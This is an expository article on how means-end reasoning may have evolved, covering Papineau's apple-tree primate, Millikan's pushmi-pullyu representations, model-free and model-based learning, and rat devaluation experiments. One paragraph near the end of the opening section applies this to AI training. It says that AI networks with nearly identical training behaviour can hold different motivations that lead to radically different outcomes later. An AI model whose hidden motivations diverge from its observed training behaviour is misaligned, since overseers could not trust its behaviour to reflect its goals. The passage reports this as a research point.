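# Evolutionary accounts of the origin of means-end reasoning

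## What means-end reasoning is and what an evolutionary account must explain

Means-end reasoning is choosing an action by combining a goal with information about what actions lead to. The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with an example in which he needs a haircut and won't have another chance for two weeks. The barber down the road will want to talk philosophy, so he decides to go to the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded and the day is fine, so he may as well walk, which means putting on these shoes now. He can work this out even if he has never walked to Camden for a haircut before, by combining his goal with what he knows about barbers, trains and shoes.

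A frog catches flies successfully without means-end reasoning. *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues, 1959) reports that the frog chooses its food by size and movement alone. It leaps at anything that is the size of an insect or worm and moves like one, including a dangled bit of meat, and it will starve to death surrounded by food that keeps still. Recordings from the frog's optic nerve revealed fibres that fire when a small object moves through their patch of the visual field but give little or no response when a straight edge or a whole dotted pattern sweeps past, so much of the sorting happens in the eye. The frog doesn't need practice either. Texas Tech University's *How Do Predators Detect Their Prey* reports that frogs snap at moving flies as soon as they change from tadpoles.

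An animal that snaps at any small moving thing does well where most such things are edible. An evolutionary account must explain why evolution would add to this behavior, and specifically when an organism benefits from holding general information and goals separately, so that it can combine them to choose an action it has never tried.

### Drives, dispositions and where the information sits

A definition of means-end reasoning must require more than acting suitably, since even sea cucumbers fit their behaviour to their circumstances, as Papineau points out in *Human Minds*. He builds his definition from simpler parts. A drive is a motivational state, such as hunger, whose function is to get the animal to do what secures one kind of outcome. A fish that feeds only when hungry has a drive. A disposition is a standing tendency to perform some behaviour B in some condition C when a particular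 drive is active.

Suppose an animal tends to do B in condition C because its ancestors obtained an outcome O by doing so. Papineau argues that this tendency carries the information that doing B in C produces O. This is general causal information, whereas the frog has plenty of information about the present scene ("small moving thing, over there"). Papineau credits a mere tendency with information because it has a biological function, and it fulfils that function only if doing B in C produces O.

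Critics may answer that this is know-how at best. Papineau replies that a disposition must have some physical basis in the animal, and that this basis combines with the drive and the perception much as a premise combines with other premises in an argument. The animal has a drive for O and perceives C, its disposition links doing B in C to getting O, and as a result it does B.

Even if he is right, information held in this way is embodied information, which exists only as a disposition to act and can be expressed only in that action. An explicit representation, by contrast, is an inner state that carries information or a goal and can combine with many others and serve many actions. It need not be conscious or take the form of a sentence, because the distinction depends on how many uses the animal can put it to.

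The philosopher Ruth Millikan (1995) calls states that lack this freedom pushmi-pullyu representations, after the animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. Such a representation both describes a situation and directs a response to it. Millikan explains the difference between directing and describing with a list of groceries, an example she takes from Elizabeth Anscombe. If the list is a shopping list and the bag doesn't match it, the bag is wrong, but if the list is an inventory of the bag, the list is wrong. A hen's food call does both, since it reports that there is food here and directs the chicks to come and eat. Millikan assumes, reasonably, that the call works on the chicks directly, without their first forming a belief about food and combining it with a desire to eat to reach a conclusion.

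On Millikan's account, such a state is simpler than a belief or a desire, not a compound of the two. A state that only describes facts is useless until the animal can combine it with one that sets a goal, and vice versa. Millikan therefore conjectures, plausibly, that separate beliefs and desires evolved later, since organisms often grow more complex by splitting a multipurpose structure into specialised ones.

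Marc Artiga argues in *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* (2014) that the idea of pushmi-pullyu representations fits badly with teleosemantics, the family of theories, including Millikan's, on which biological function fixes what a state represents. If those theories are right and simple representations are pushmi-pullyu, then all representations are, and the contrast with pure beliefs disappears. But this objection concerns how states get their content, and the evolutionary question requires only that some inner states lead to one response while others can enter into many.

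### Learning without reasoning

Animals also acquire dispositions during their lives. In instrumental conditioning, an animal does something, a reward follows, and the animal becomes more likely to do it again in those conditions. A pigeon pecks a lit disc, gets grain, and goes on pecking lit discs. The information is still in the disposition, but it now comes from the pigeon's own past instead of its ancestors'.

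In Pavlovian conditioning, an animal learns to associate two stimuli without having to do anything to produce them. If a dog often hears a bell just before food appears, it comes to respond to the bell as it did to the food. When it is hungry and hears the bell, it goes to where the food usually arrives.

In secondary reinforcement, something that has preceded a reward becomes rewarding itself. If an animal regularly passes a certain landmark on its way to feed, it comes to want to pass the landmark. Passing it can then strengthen other behaviour, even when no meal follows. The effect disappears once the animal has passed the landmark enough times without feeding afterwards.

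Researchers who build learning programs draw a related line. Model-free choice goes by stored values of past actions; model-based choice works out consequences from a model of the world. In the model-free method that Spurrett describes in *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, the learner compares the reward it gets with the reward it expected and uses the mismatch to correct itself. In its barest form the rule is:

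new value = old value + α × (reward received − old value)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far a single experience moves the stored value.

Suppose a hen has two paths from its coop. The left one leads to wheat and has a stored value of 10; the right one leads to barley and has a value of 5. One day the wheat goes bad, and the hen learns this inside the coop, when the farmer feeds it a handful and it falls ill. A model-free hen still turns left the next morning. With a learning rate α of 0.2 and a reward of zero, the value of the left path drops to 8, then 6.4, 5.1 and 4.1, so the hen makes four wasted trips before it switches. A model-based hen stores separately that the left path leads to wheat and that wheat is now worthless, so it turns right the first morning. The model-free hen could not do this because it stored only a single value for the path, which combined where the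 path led with how good that place was.

Experimenters use this difference to tell goal-directed choice from habit. *Devaluation and sequential decisions* explains that when an outcome suddenly loses its value, goal-directed choice adapts quickly, while habit adapts only after new experience of the reward. "Goal-directed" and "habitual" are the older psychological terms, and researchers still pair them with "model-based" and "model-free", as in *Motivational control of habits* (2025).

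One animal can have both means-end reasoning and habits. *Model-based learning protects against forming habits* (Gillan, Otto and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of learning to drive. A beginner plans each manoeuvre, but with practice the gear changes become automatic and take less effort. A creature that can reason often stops doing so once a task becomes routine, which hints that reasoning has a disadvantage.

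### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Cognition* (2021) describes cognition as what permits flexible, goal-oriented behaviour, but warns that simple mechanisms can produce sophisticated-looking activity. Conditioning is the standard example. Enquist and colleagues, in *The power of associative learning and the ontogeny of optimal behaviour* (2016), modelled chaining, in which secondary reinforcement passes value back from a meal to the step before it, then to the step before that. Their model has three simple equations. One picks a behaviour by comparing stored values, and the other two update what the animal has learned, using only what is in front of it. The model can still optimise whole sequences of behaviour, which an observer who saw only the finished sequence might well call a plan.

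One well-known study reported that apes save tools for later use, and another that ravens plan for tool use and bartering. *What can associative learning do for planning?* (Lind, 2018) simulated both studies with a model that combines Pavlovian and instrumental conditioning, and the model produced behaviour that looked like planning. The apes and ravens may have relied on more than conditioning, but their success in those tasks can't settle whether they did.

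Some researchers think the sceptics' explanations have been accepted too easily. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* (2020), a review of work on birds, cites chicks that get round a barrier by first moving away from the thing they want, with no prior experience of such problems. This is evidence against the view that learned associations explain all intelligent behaviour. It is weaker evidence that chicks reason, because a chick might inherit a way of dealing with barriers just as a frog inherits a way of dealing with flies. Halina, in *Unlimited Associative Learning as a Null Hypothesis*, argues that a powerful enough form of associative learning can explain the standard causal-reasoning tasks, but that researchers should respond by testing a wider range of hypotheses about how animals process information, rather than by running more studies to rule out associative learning.

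This is why so much of the debate is about novel action. Inherited responses come from what worked for an animal's ancestors, and conditioned habits come from what worked for the animal itself. If an animal does something because it will get the animal what it wants, and that action has never succeeded before, past success can't directly explain it.

Papineau observes that the dog passes a weak version of the test, since neither it nor its ancestors need ever have gained anything by approaching at the sound of a bell. But approaching food had been rewarded before, and Pavlovian conditioning merely attached this old action to a new signal. He therefore requires a strongly novel action, meaning one done for an outcome that neither the animal nor its ancestors ever obtained by that action. Even this stricter test may be too weak, since he thinks secondary reinforcement can explain how rats pass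 it. Failing the test also doesn't show that an animal can't reason, because the animal may have had no motive to act.

### What an evolutionary account owes

To explain why means-end reasoning evolved, an account has to identify a benefit that a simpler animal in the same surroundings would miss, not just show that reasoning is useful. Spurrett starts from Peter Godfrey-Smith's environmental complexity thesis, which holds that the function of cognition is to enable an agent to deal with environmental complexity. Complexity here means variety that matters to the organism. Hair cells on a cockroach's head detect gusts of air and set it running, and because predators cause enough of those gusts, this works however much else in its surroundings varies. The case for anything more elaborate begins where easily detected cues are no longer a good guide to what to do.

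Spurrett requires that the gains in behaviour outweigh the demands of the cognition, which for means-end reasoning include brain tissue, energy and time spent thinking while something else acts. Means-end reasoning must also be compared with the best less demanding alternative, whether a fixed response or learning by trial and error. Such alternatives are easy to underestimate. Giant sea slugs eat almost any animal matter they meet, including other sea slugs and their eggs, but they don't eat their own eggs while laying them. Spurrett reports that the laying slug releases a hormone that inhibits movement of its mouth, so it doesn't need to recognise its offspring or want them to live.

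Lastly, the account must explain how means-end reasoning could have evolved in steps. Papineau insists that each new development must build on the systems already there and bring some immediate advantage. Millikan's argument shows why this requirement is hard to meet, since pure descriptions and pure goals are useless to an animal without the capacity to combine them, and that capacity is useless without them. Some intermediate stage must therefore have been useful in its own right. Spurrett proposes a ranking of the available actions, which model-free learners use effectively without any model of the world. He claims to have shown only that this route is coherent and fits what neuroscientists know about brains, not that any lineage took it.

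The literature often conflates two questions: when means-end reasoning is advantageous, and which lineages have it. In *The Evolution of Means-End Cognition*, Papineau (2001) answered the second by saying that humans can learn a new means by observation, whereas other animals learn only first-hand. In *Human Minds* he gave up that view after reading about experiments with quail, and admitted that every ability he had proposed as uniquely human had turned up in some other species. His change of view doesn't affect the question of when the ability is advantageous. Daniel Dennett's "tower", which ranks creatures by how they generate and test possible actions, raises both questions. According to Godfrey-Smith's *Towers and Trees*, Dennett meant its floors as genuine historical stages, though not as a complete map of how minds evolved. An argument about when an ability is advantageous can be sound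 even if several lineages evolved it separately, or if some lineage that would have benefited from it never did.

Four conditions that would favour means-end reasoning recur in the answers. The first is novel options. An animal that faces the same choices as its ancestors can rely on a stock of ready responses, but a stored value is no help with an option that nobody has tried. The second is varied goals. Knowing that the left path leads to wheat is worth storing separately only if the hen's interest in wheat comes and goes. The third is harmful trial and error, since habits form through mistakes, and some mistakes waste a season or kill. The fourth is that computation must take little enough time and energy for the answer to arrive while it is still useful. These conditions need not occur together. An animal might constantly meet new options while pursuing a single goal, or have many goals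 but be able to learn safely and slowly by trial and error.

The same question arises for artificial neural networks, which are trained by adjusting numerical weights. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* explains that reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whichever internal patterns led to the rewarded actions, so training favours some mechanisms over others much as selection does, although it alters one network instead of sorting a population. A collection of narrow habits may receive full reward if training offers only a few kinds of incentive, but it tends to do worse than a more general motivation when new situations keep arriving. Good performance is no better a guide to the mechanism in these networks than in ravens. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can come from different motivations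 and lead to radically different outcomes later.

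## Papineau's proposal: information locked in dispositions

In *The Evolution of Knowledge* (2000), Papineau imagines a creature without means-end reasoning, which he calls "unthinking", to show what such reasoning adds. The creature perceives, acts and learns, sometimes with great sophistication, but it never puts two general facts together to work out what to do.

In *Human Minds* (2003), Papineau explains why he starts with simple minds. A few scraps of tooth and bone from the last five million years reveal little about how human thinking evolved. But natural selection must have been able to add any distinctively human ability to those our ancestors already had within that time, so it helps to know what simpler minds can do.

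### From a fixed response to learning

The simplest possible creature would always give the same response. Its rule would be "do B". An organism that pumped water through its body day and night to filter out food would come close.

Most animals' responses depend on circumstances, so their rules have the form "if C, do B". A creature that snaps only when something small moves past doesn't waste effort on empty water. But if this is its whole rule, it will snap just as readily when it is full.

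A drive fixes that by changing the rule to "if C, and the drive for O is active, do B", so the creature feeds only when it is hungry. A creature with several drives also needs a way to settle conflicts between them, for instance when it is hungry and the food is near a predator. In Papineau's model, the links between perception and behaviour settle these conflicts using information about the creature's current needs.

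Learning changes where the rule comes from but leaves its form the same, and this turns out to matter a great deal.

Papineau's unthinking creature has input modules, specialised systems that extract information about the present scene. They detect the edges of objects, recognise plants and identify faces. Its output modules produce behaviour, from reaching and walking to making a sandwich or telling off a cheat. Links between the input and output modules determine what the creature does, given what it perceives and needs. Experience can reshape any part of the system.

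Different parts of this creature hold different pieces of general information. Its visual system judges that there is an edge when a certain pattern of light falls on the retina, which works only because such patterns have nearly always come from edges. Its legs push with a certain force on a slope, which works only because that much force carries it far enough up. If it shakes a certain kind of tree whenever it is hungry, that works only because shaking those trees brings down fruit. But the creature has nowhere to combine these pieces of information, so it can't draw a conclusion about an action that its existing links would never produce.

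Papineau suspects that a great deal of human behaviour needs nothing beyond this. He thinks of means-end reasoning as an addition to an older system that still controls most of what we do.

### Why a drive makes a difference

Papineau holds that a creature represents causal facts as soon as it has drives. A drive's biological function determines what it represents, just as a disposition's does. Hunger, for example, exists to produce behaviour that gets food, so it represents food as the outcome to be obtained. *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* also applies teleosemantics to behavioural dispositions.

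Drives help to identify which outcome the information is about, which is one reason to start with them. When a creature without drives snaps at a fly, the snap catches the fly, fills the creature's stomach and keeps it alive, but nothing inside the creature marks out one of these effects as the goal. Hunger, by contrast, comes on when a creature lacks food, goes away when it has eaten, and activates a range of behaviours that have little in common except that they lead to food. This gives us a reason to treat food as the goal and the behaviours as means to it.

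The information is still tied to its use. Camp and Shupe, in *Instrumental Reasoning in Nonhuman Animals*, give "food-to-eat" and "predator-to-avoid" as examples of simpler creatures' representations. Such a creature can't think about food apart from eating it, so it can't consider what else it might do with the food.

### Apples and predators

Papineau's main example concerns a primate with two dispositions. When it is hungry, it shakes apple trees to bring down the fruit. When a predator threatens it, it throws any apples within reach.

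| Active drive | Condition | Behaviour | Information embodied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger | An apple tree is nearby | Shake the tree | Shaking the tree produces apples |
| Safety | A predator is near and apples are to hand | Throw the apples | Throwing apples repels predators |

Now suppose that a predator appears when the primate has just eaten, and that the only apples are still on the tree. A person who knew the two facts in the last column would know to shake the tree for apples to throw, but the primate doesn't shake it. Its drive for safety is active, but it has no apples to throw, so the second disposition isn't triggered. The tree is there, but the primate isn't hungry, so the first isn't triggered either. As Papineau puts it, nothing in the primate makes a predator, as opposed to hunger, a stimulus to shaking trees.

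The primate has both premises and can act on each, but it cannot connect them. To do that, it would need to treat "shaking the tree produces apples" as a fact about trees and apples, and it can use that fact only by shaking trees when hungry.

The test works only if the primate is full. A hungry one might shake the tree for food, then notice the predator and throw the fallen apples, and an observer might mistake this for a plan.

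Natural selection could give the primate a third disposition, to shake trees when predators appear. If some of its ancestors had genes that made them do this, they would have had apples to throw, and the genes would probably have spread. Conditioning could instill the same disposition within one lifetime. But having the first two dispositions isn't enough to produce the third, since both routes require that the primate or an ancestor has already shaken a tree under threat and benefited from it.

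The example shows where reasoning would have an advantage. If predators often catch these primates under apple trees with no apples to hand, selection can supply the missing disposition, and reasoning adds little. Reasoning adds more when a useful combination is new or too rare for selection to act on, or when learning it by trial and error is dangerous. To acquire the third disposition by conditioning, the primate would have to shake a tree by luck while a predator was attacking, and then survive. The example doesn't settle whether the benefit would outweigh the disadvantages of having a brain that could do the reasoning.

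### How much can dispositions combine?

Pieces of embodied information can combine to some extent. Papineau describes Pavlov's dog as drawing an inference when it approaches at the sound of a bell. The dog has an association that carries the information that bells are followed by food, and a disposition that carries the information that approaching food leads to eating. Together they produce a disposition to approach when the bell sounds, which carries the information that doing so leads to eating. This third piece of information follows from the first two.

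The dog can combine its two pieces of information because both involve the same inner state. The bell activates the state that normally registers food, and that state triggers the approach. The primate cannot combine its two pieces because its first disposition ends in a behaviour, shaking, and the apples this would produce are out in the world. Until they fall, the primate has no inner state that could connect the predator to the shaking.

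In a footnote, Papineau suggests that an innate desire for apples as such would be enough to make the primate shake the tree when a predator appears, even though none of its ancestors ever did. Predators would trigger the desire, because apples helped its ancestors fight them off, and the desire would trigger shaking, because shaking helped its ancestors eat. Secondary reinforcement could produce a similar desire within one lifetime.

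This complicates the argument, because a slightly different primate can combine the two facts that the original primate can't, and it still has nothing that resembles a general power of reasoning. So the limitation comes partly from having only a few broad drives, such as hunger and fear. Explicit representation remains distinctive in its range. The modified primate can connect predators to trees because it happens to have an intermediate desire for apples. If it needed to shake a tree to distract a rival or clear a path, it would have to have another suitable desire already.

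### What explicit general information would add

As Papineau defines it, the unthinking creature lacks a mechanism that combines different items of general information to select behaviour. A primate with such a mechanism could use the fact that shaking brings down apples whether it was hungry, was frightened or wanted to distract a rival.

Papineau thinks humans can clearly do this, whether or not other animals can. Before the first rocket went to the moon, nobody could have learned by trial and error that a rocket built that way would get there. Engineers had to infer it from a mass of general information gathered for other purposes.

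The goal can be as new as the means. In the 2000 paper, Papineau mainly wants to explain how people manage feats that demand great accuracy when experiments show that their quick judgements are often wrong. One of his examples is a test for a cancer that 1% of people like you have. The test detects every case, but it also gives a positive result for 10% of people without the cancer. If you test positive, how likely are you to have the cancer? Most people do badly on problems like this. Of 1,000 such people, 10 have the cancer and all 10 test positive, but so do 99 of the 990 who don't have it. Only 10 of the 109 positive results are correct, so the probability is about 9%.

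People can learn to get such problems right by noticing that their intuitions mislead them, finding a method that gives true answers, and using it. On Papineau's account, this is means-end reasoning with true belief as the goal and a method of calculation as the means. An unthinking creature might come to calculate if somebody rewarded it for doing so, but it couldn't work out that calculation would give it the truth and choose to calculate for that reason.

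### Why specialised modules aren't enough

Papineau came to the subject through evolutionary psychology, whose proponents compare the mind to a Swiss Army knife. They think it is a set of specialised tools, or modules, that evolved for particular tasks such as recognising faces, choosing mates and detecting cheats. They often write that people "decide" what to do using the outputs of these modules. But they don't describe the system that makes the decisions, and Papineau thinks they tend to overlook the need for one.

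Papineau's own trip to the barber shows the difficulty. A module for judging people might identify the barber as talkative, and a module for finding the way might supply the route to Camden Town, but neither could produce the conclusion that Papineau should put on his walking shoes.

Papineau thinks a mind made of modules is missing a system that can combine information from different modules in selecting behaviour, and he is happy to call this system an extra module for means-end reasoning. His complaint differs from that of the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who objected that such a mind would need a controller to decide which module to switch on. Papineau rejects Fodor's objection because he sees no reason why the brain couldn't be structured so that the right module becomes active without anything in charge.

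A defender of the Swiss Army knife would concede a good deal by accepting the extra module, even if they said that nothing important had changed. A module for recognising faces can be simple and fast because it deals only with faces, whereas a module for means-end reasoning has to accept information about nearly anything. This makes it quite similar to the "central system" that Fodor proposed and that evolutionary psychologists generally distrust. Papineau allows that they may be right to reject Fodor's version, but they still need something that performs the same function.

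### Did it begin as a by-product?

A trait can be useful without having evolved for that use. People are good at arithmetic and music, but probably not because natural selection favoured arithmeticians and musicians. Other abilities made these practices possible, and culture developed them. Biologists call such a side effect a spandrel. Means-end reasoning might also be a spandrel, made possible by language or the understanding of other minds.

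Papineau finds this implausible if it means that selection played no part in means-end reasoning itself. Reasoning is useful only if it changes what the creature does. In an unthinking creature, genes and conditioning set all the links that lead to behaviour, so a conclusion couldn't change them. A person who decides to post a letter at the next postbox sets up a temporary link between seeing a postbox and posting the letter, while deciding to eat fish instead of meat from now on sets up a lasting link. Papineau argues that culture alone couldn't have created this power to reset dispositions, and that some biological change must have made it possible.

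This argument does not rule out that means-end reasoning is more of a by-product than Papineau allows. If our ancestors already responded to spoken commands, much as chicks respond to a hen's food call, then a conclusion put into words could have worked as a command to oneself. Selection would still have built the link from speech to action, as Papineau says it must, but it may have done so for obedience or cooperation.

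Papineau thinks the truth lies between that extreme and its opposite, a complex faculty that evolved solely for means-end reasoning. For example, language or the understanding of minds might have come first, and a small genetic change might then have allowed thinking within that faculty to influence behaviour.

Papineau doubts that the understanding of minds came before means-end reasoning, because the two main theories of how people understand each other already assume such reasoning. In one, people apply a theory of how minds work, which involves reasoning with general facts. In the other, people predict what somebody will decide by using their own decision-making to simulate it, and a creature could hardly simulate means-end reasoning if it couldn't do any.

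This is a stronger objection to the simulation theory than to its rival. A creature might have been able to reason with general facts only when they were about minds, just as it might have had a system that dealt only with faces. Later changes could have let it reason with general facts about trees and tools too. So the argument shows that some reasoning with general facts must come with an understanding of minds, but not that the ability to reason with general facts about any subject had to come first.

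Papineau concludes that language need not have come after means-end reasoning. He first thought it must have, because if language evolved to give people more information, it would have been little use to creatures that couldn't draw conclusions from what they heard. But an unthinking creature can act on the news that a tiger is coming or that there is fruit in a certain tree, because it is already disposed to run from tigers and climb for fruit. Language might therefore have started with reports of particular facts and come to express general ones later, along with some change that allowed conclusions drawn from them to affect behaviour.

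Papineau has no definite objection to that history, but he is equally open to the idea that means-end reasoning began before language. One reason is the large gap between an unthinking creature and one that can discuss general facts. If some animals without language could already use general information to set new dispositions, language could have influenced behaviour through that existing ability. Whichever came first, he expects that each then helped the other evolve.

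In *Human Minds*, Papineau points out that calling language the key also leaves unexplained what people do with it that makes such a difference. If they use it to reason about means and ends, an account of language has to explain that ability as well.

### Is embodied information really representation?

Critics can accept everything Papineau says about the primate and still deny that it represents any causal facts. The primate's supposed premise about shaking trees appears in only one argument, whereas a premise in a real argument can appear in others too. It seems more natural to say only that the primate shakes trees and that this tends to work.

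Papineau replies that this sets the standard for representation too high. It assumes that a mind either performs general logical operations on sentence-like representations or has no representation and no inference at all. Both sides of a long dispute make this assumption, he says. Researchers on animal learning mostly reserve representation for the higher mammals, or even for humans alone, while those who think of the mind as a computer find it throughout the animal kingdom. Papineau thinks representation can exist in systems that support only a few inferences. New mechanisms can then extend the range, and each will probably have limits. He argues that we have no chance of understanding how the ability built up if we refuse to speak of representation until a creature can make every inference.

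This is a good reason to use the word his way, but the apple-tree argument doesn't depend on that usage. A critic who says the primate merely has a useful habit still has to explain how a creature could come to use the connection between shaking and apples for purposes other than eating. Papineau's terms make the gradual steps easier to describe but don't narrow the gap between the two dispositions.

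### Hurley and reasons within a domain

In *Making Sense of Animals*, the philosopher Susan Hurley argues that an animal can act for reasons of its own without conceptualising those reasons or being capable of general inference. Such an animal has no fixed response to what it perceives, because its action also depends on its intentions and on at least a primitive kind of practical rationality. It can separate means from ends, because when one way of getting what it wants fails, it can try another. Hurley argues that it can do this within a limited domain even if it cannot apply the same reasoning elsewhere.

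A creature can try several means to an end without meeting Papineau's definition. An unthinking creature could have three dispositions that all help satisfy its hunger, such as shaking the tree, climbing it and searching the ground. If shaking failed, the sight of apples still on the tree might trigger climbing. The creature would seem to be pursuing one end by different means, but selection or conditioning would have produced each disposition separately. To meet the definition, it would have to infer from other information that some further means would work.

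Hurley's point about domains still holds despite this reply. An animal might combine general facts about its companions to work out that grooming one would win another's support, yet be unable to combine two facts about trees and apples. It would then reason about means and ends only in its social life. Papineau has little reason to reject this, since he already expects minds to gain the power of inference piece by piece.

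The conditions that favour means-end reasoning need not hold in every part of an animal's life. A primate species might eat the same few fruits for thousands of generations while its members' alliances and rivalries changed every season. Fixed dispositions would serve these primates well for finding food but badly for dealing with each other. Selection could then have favoured a limited ability to reason about companions long before any animal could apply that ability to everything it knew.

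## Rats that combine two separate lessons

The primate in Papineau's apple-tree example has two useful pieces of information but can't combine them. In the late 1980s, the psychologists Anthony Dickinson and G. R. Dawson gave rats a similar problem, which the rats solved only after a particular kind of lesson.

### The chain and the lever

Dickinson and Dawson first trained rats that were hungry but not thirsty. Each rat could press a lever or pull a chain. One action produced dry food pellets and the other a solution of sucrose (table sugar) in water. Some rats got the solution from the lever and others from the chain, so a preference for levers couldn't explain the results. For simplicity, we will suppose that the chain always gave the solution. Pellets and solution both satisfy hunger, but only the solution satisfies thirst.

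The experimenters then made the rats thirsty instead of hungry and put them back with the lever and chain, which now produced nothing. Psychologists call this testing in extinction. Because the rats got no reward during the test, their choices had to come from what they had learned earlier.

In *Incentive learning and the motivational control of instrumental performance by thirst*, Lopez, Balleine and Dickinson (1992) report that thirsty rats favoured the action that had produced a solution to drink only if they had already drunk it while thirsty. This earlier drinking took place in separate sessions, with no lever or chain available. Rats without that experience showed no preference.

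The lesson worked whether it came before or after the training, but the rats had to drink the solution itself while thirsty. Drinking plain water while thirsty made no difference, so experience of thirst alone was not enough. Dickinson and Dawson called the process incentive learning, in which an animal learns what an outcome is worth to it in a given state by consuming the outcome in that state.

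Lopez and colleagues found the same thing when they varied only the rats' thirst. They let 32 rats taste a flavoured drink, half while very thirsty and half after free access to water. All the rats then learned, while very thirsty, to press a lever for the drink. Before the test, half of each group had free access to water.

| State when first tasting the drink | State at the test | Presses at the test, as a share of the last training session |
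|---|---|---|
| Very thirsty | Very thirsty | 53% |
| Not thirsty | Very thirsty | 66% |
| Very thirsty | Not thirsty | 107% |
| Not thirsty | Not thirsty | 40% |

Rats that were no longer thirsty kept pressing at full rate if they had only ever had the drink while thirsty. Only the rats that had also tasted it when not thirsty pressed reliably less than the rest. This counts against the simplest account of drives, in which thirst powers the behaviour and both fade together. The rats that kept pressing seem to have relied on a stored, outdated estimate of how good the drink was.

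A further experiment used 36 rats, two drinks and two actions. When the rats were no longer thirsty, they cut back mainly on the action that had produced the drink they had previously tasted when not thirsty. A general association between the chamber and good things to drink couldn't produce this result, because the chamber was paired equally with both drinks. The rats must have remembered something about which action produced which drink.

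Rats do not always need such a lesson. When experimenters trained thirsty rats with sucrose solution and salt water, then tested them hungry, the rats favoured the action that had earned sucrose, without any special experience. Dickinson and Dawson attributed this to an asymmetry between hunger and thirst. A plausible reason is that rats short of water also eat less, so the thirsty rats were also hungry during training and had already learned that sucrose relieves hunger.

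### Why this was a strongly novel action

Papineau's first hypothesis about animals was that they can't combine separate causal facts to choose a strongly novel action, one that has never brought them or their ancestors the outcome they are after. The rats seem to do this. They weren't thirsty when they pulled the chain in training, and there was no chain when they drank the solution while thirsty, so pulling the chain had never relieved their thirst. None of their ancestors had relieved thirst with a chain either. Pulling the chain to quench thirst is therefore a strongly novel action, and Papineau gave up the hypothesis.

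That verdict depends on how we describe the rat's goal. Pulling the chain is new as a way to quench thirst, but it has worked many times as a way to get the solution. If the goal is the solution, the only new thing is that thirst now makes the rat want it. Papineau's explanation uses this second description.

### Two beliefs or two dispositions

Dickinson explained the choice as an inference. In training, the rat learned that pulling the chain leads to the solution, and later it learned that the solution quenches thirst. When thirsty, it combines the two lessons and concludes that it should pull the chain. He argued in 1985 that the rat must hold its knowledge of actions and goals in a "propositional-like form", something like a sentence, because only then could practical inference work on it.

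During training, the solution was no more rewarding than the pellets, since both satisfied hunger. If reward had simply strengthened whatever the rat did, the rat would have acquired tendencies to pull and to press, but no record of which action produced which food. Yet it later behaves as if it has such a record.

Papineau agrees that the rat makes an inference, but he thinks it can do so without anything like sentences. His account has four steps:

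1. In training, the solution regularly comes just before the rat's hunger eases. By secondary reinforcement, the rat comes to want the solution for itself.
2. Getting the solution now works as a reward, so it strengthens whatever produced it. The rat becomes disposed to pull the chain when it wants the solution.
3. The rat drinks the solution while thirsty and its thirst eases. From then on, thirst arouses the desire for the solution.
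4. Back in the chamber, thirst arouses the desire, and the desire triggers the pull.

The second step contains the record that puzzled Dickinson. Pulling is linked to wanting the solution and pressing to wanting pellets, and these desires are different even though both foods satisfy the same hunger. The account also explains why rats that have never drunk the solution while thirsty fail, since their thirst has no connection to the desire for it.

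Dickinson's account explains the failure equally well, since an untaught rat lacks one of the two premises. Both accounts also allow the lesson to come before the training. The basic experiment therefore can't decide between them, and it would be a mistake to prefer Papineau's because it sounds simpler. Heyes (2011), in *Simple Minds*, argues that associative explanations of animal behaviour should be taken seriously but not accepted by default. To choose between an associative explanation and a more cognitive one, researchers have to specify both in enough detail to yield different predictions.

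Heyes shows how to do this using an experiment on chimpanzees. A chimpanzee could choose a token that brought banana wrapped in noisy paper for itself, or one that brought it for both itself and a neighbour, and tended to choose the second. The experimenters took this as evidence of concern for others. But if the chimpanzee had come to like the rustle of the paper because it preceded banana, the token that fed both animals gave it two pleasant rustles instead of one. This explanation uses secondary reinforcement, as Papineau's does, and researchers could test it by wrapping the banana in something silent.

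### Spoiling the outcome

Outcome devaluation is the standard test for separating goal-directed action from habit. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for some food, then, away from the lever, makes the food less attractive by letting the rat eat its fill or making it ill after eating. The rat then returns to the lever, which no longer delivers food. If it presses less than rats whose food is still good, it must have connected the lever with that food and the food with its new value.

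Dickinson learned something about this test on holiday in Sicily. He tried watermelon for the first time at a market and found it excellent for thirst. That evening he drank enough red wine to make himself sick. When he was next thirsty, he happily set off for the market again, but the watermelon disgusted him when he tasted it. The sickness had given him an aversion to the unfamiliar fruit, but this didn't affect his plans until he tried it again.

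Balleine and Dickinson ran a version of the holiday with rats in 1991. The rats pressed a lever for sucrose solution and then received an injection that made them ill. Half got the injection immediately, which creates an aversion to the sucrose, and the other half got it six hours later, which doesn't. Half of each group then drank sucrose again, away from the lever, while the rest drank water. Savanah, in *Can Rats Reason?* (2015), gives the results of the test that followed.

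| Illness | Drink before the test | Lever presses | Visits to the food tray |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Sucrose | 62 | 61 |
| Immediate | Water | 130 | 53 |
| Six hours later | Sucrose | 120 | 110 |
| Six hours later | Water | 132 | 148 |

The rats that had an aversion to sucrose but hadn't tasted it since kept pressing as much as rats with no aversion. Those that had tasted it again pressed about half as much. The rats had to taste sucrose again before its new value affected what they did to get it. However, Robert Rescorla later reported devaluation effects, in the early 1990s, that cast doubt on whether the second taste is always necessary.

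Visits to the food tray, by contrast, were low in both groups that had an aversion, whether or not the rats had tasted the sucrose again. *Motivational control of goal directed action* distinguishes two processes that could account for this. In the Pavlovian process, cues associated with an outcome influence the animal according to its current state, even if it has never experienced the outcome in that state. In the instrumental process, which depends on knowing what an action leads to, the animal has to learn the outcome's value first.

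An experiment by Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge shows how much the Pavlovian process can do. They taught rats that a squirt of disgustingly salty water came whenever a small stick appeared, and the rats began to avoid the stick. Then they injected the rats with chemicals that create a severe craving for salt, which these rats had never felt before. According to *Incentive learning vs Dead Sea salt experiment*, the rats almost immediately went to the stick and gnawed at it, though they had never had a chance to learn that salt water is good when they need salt.

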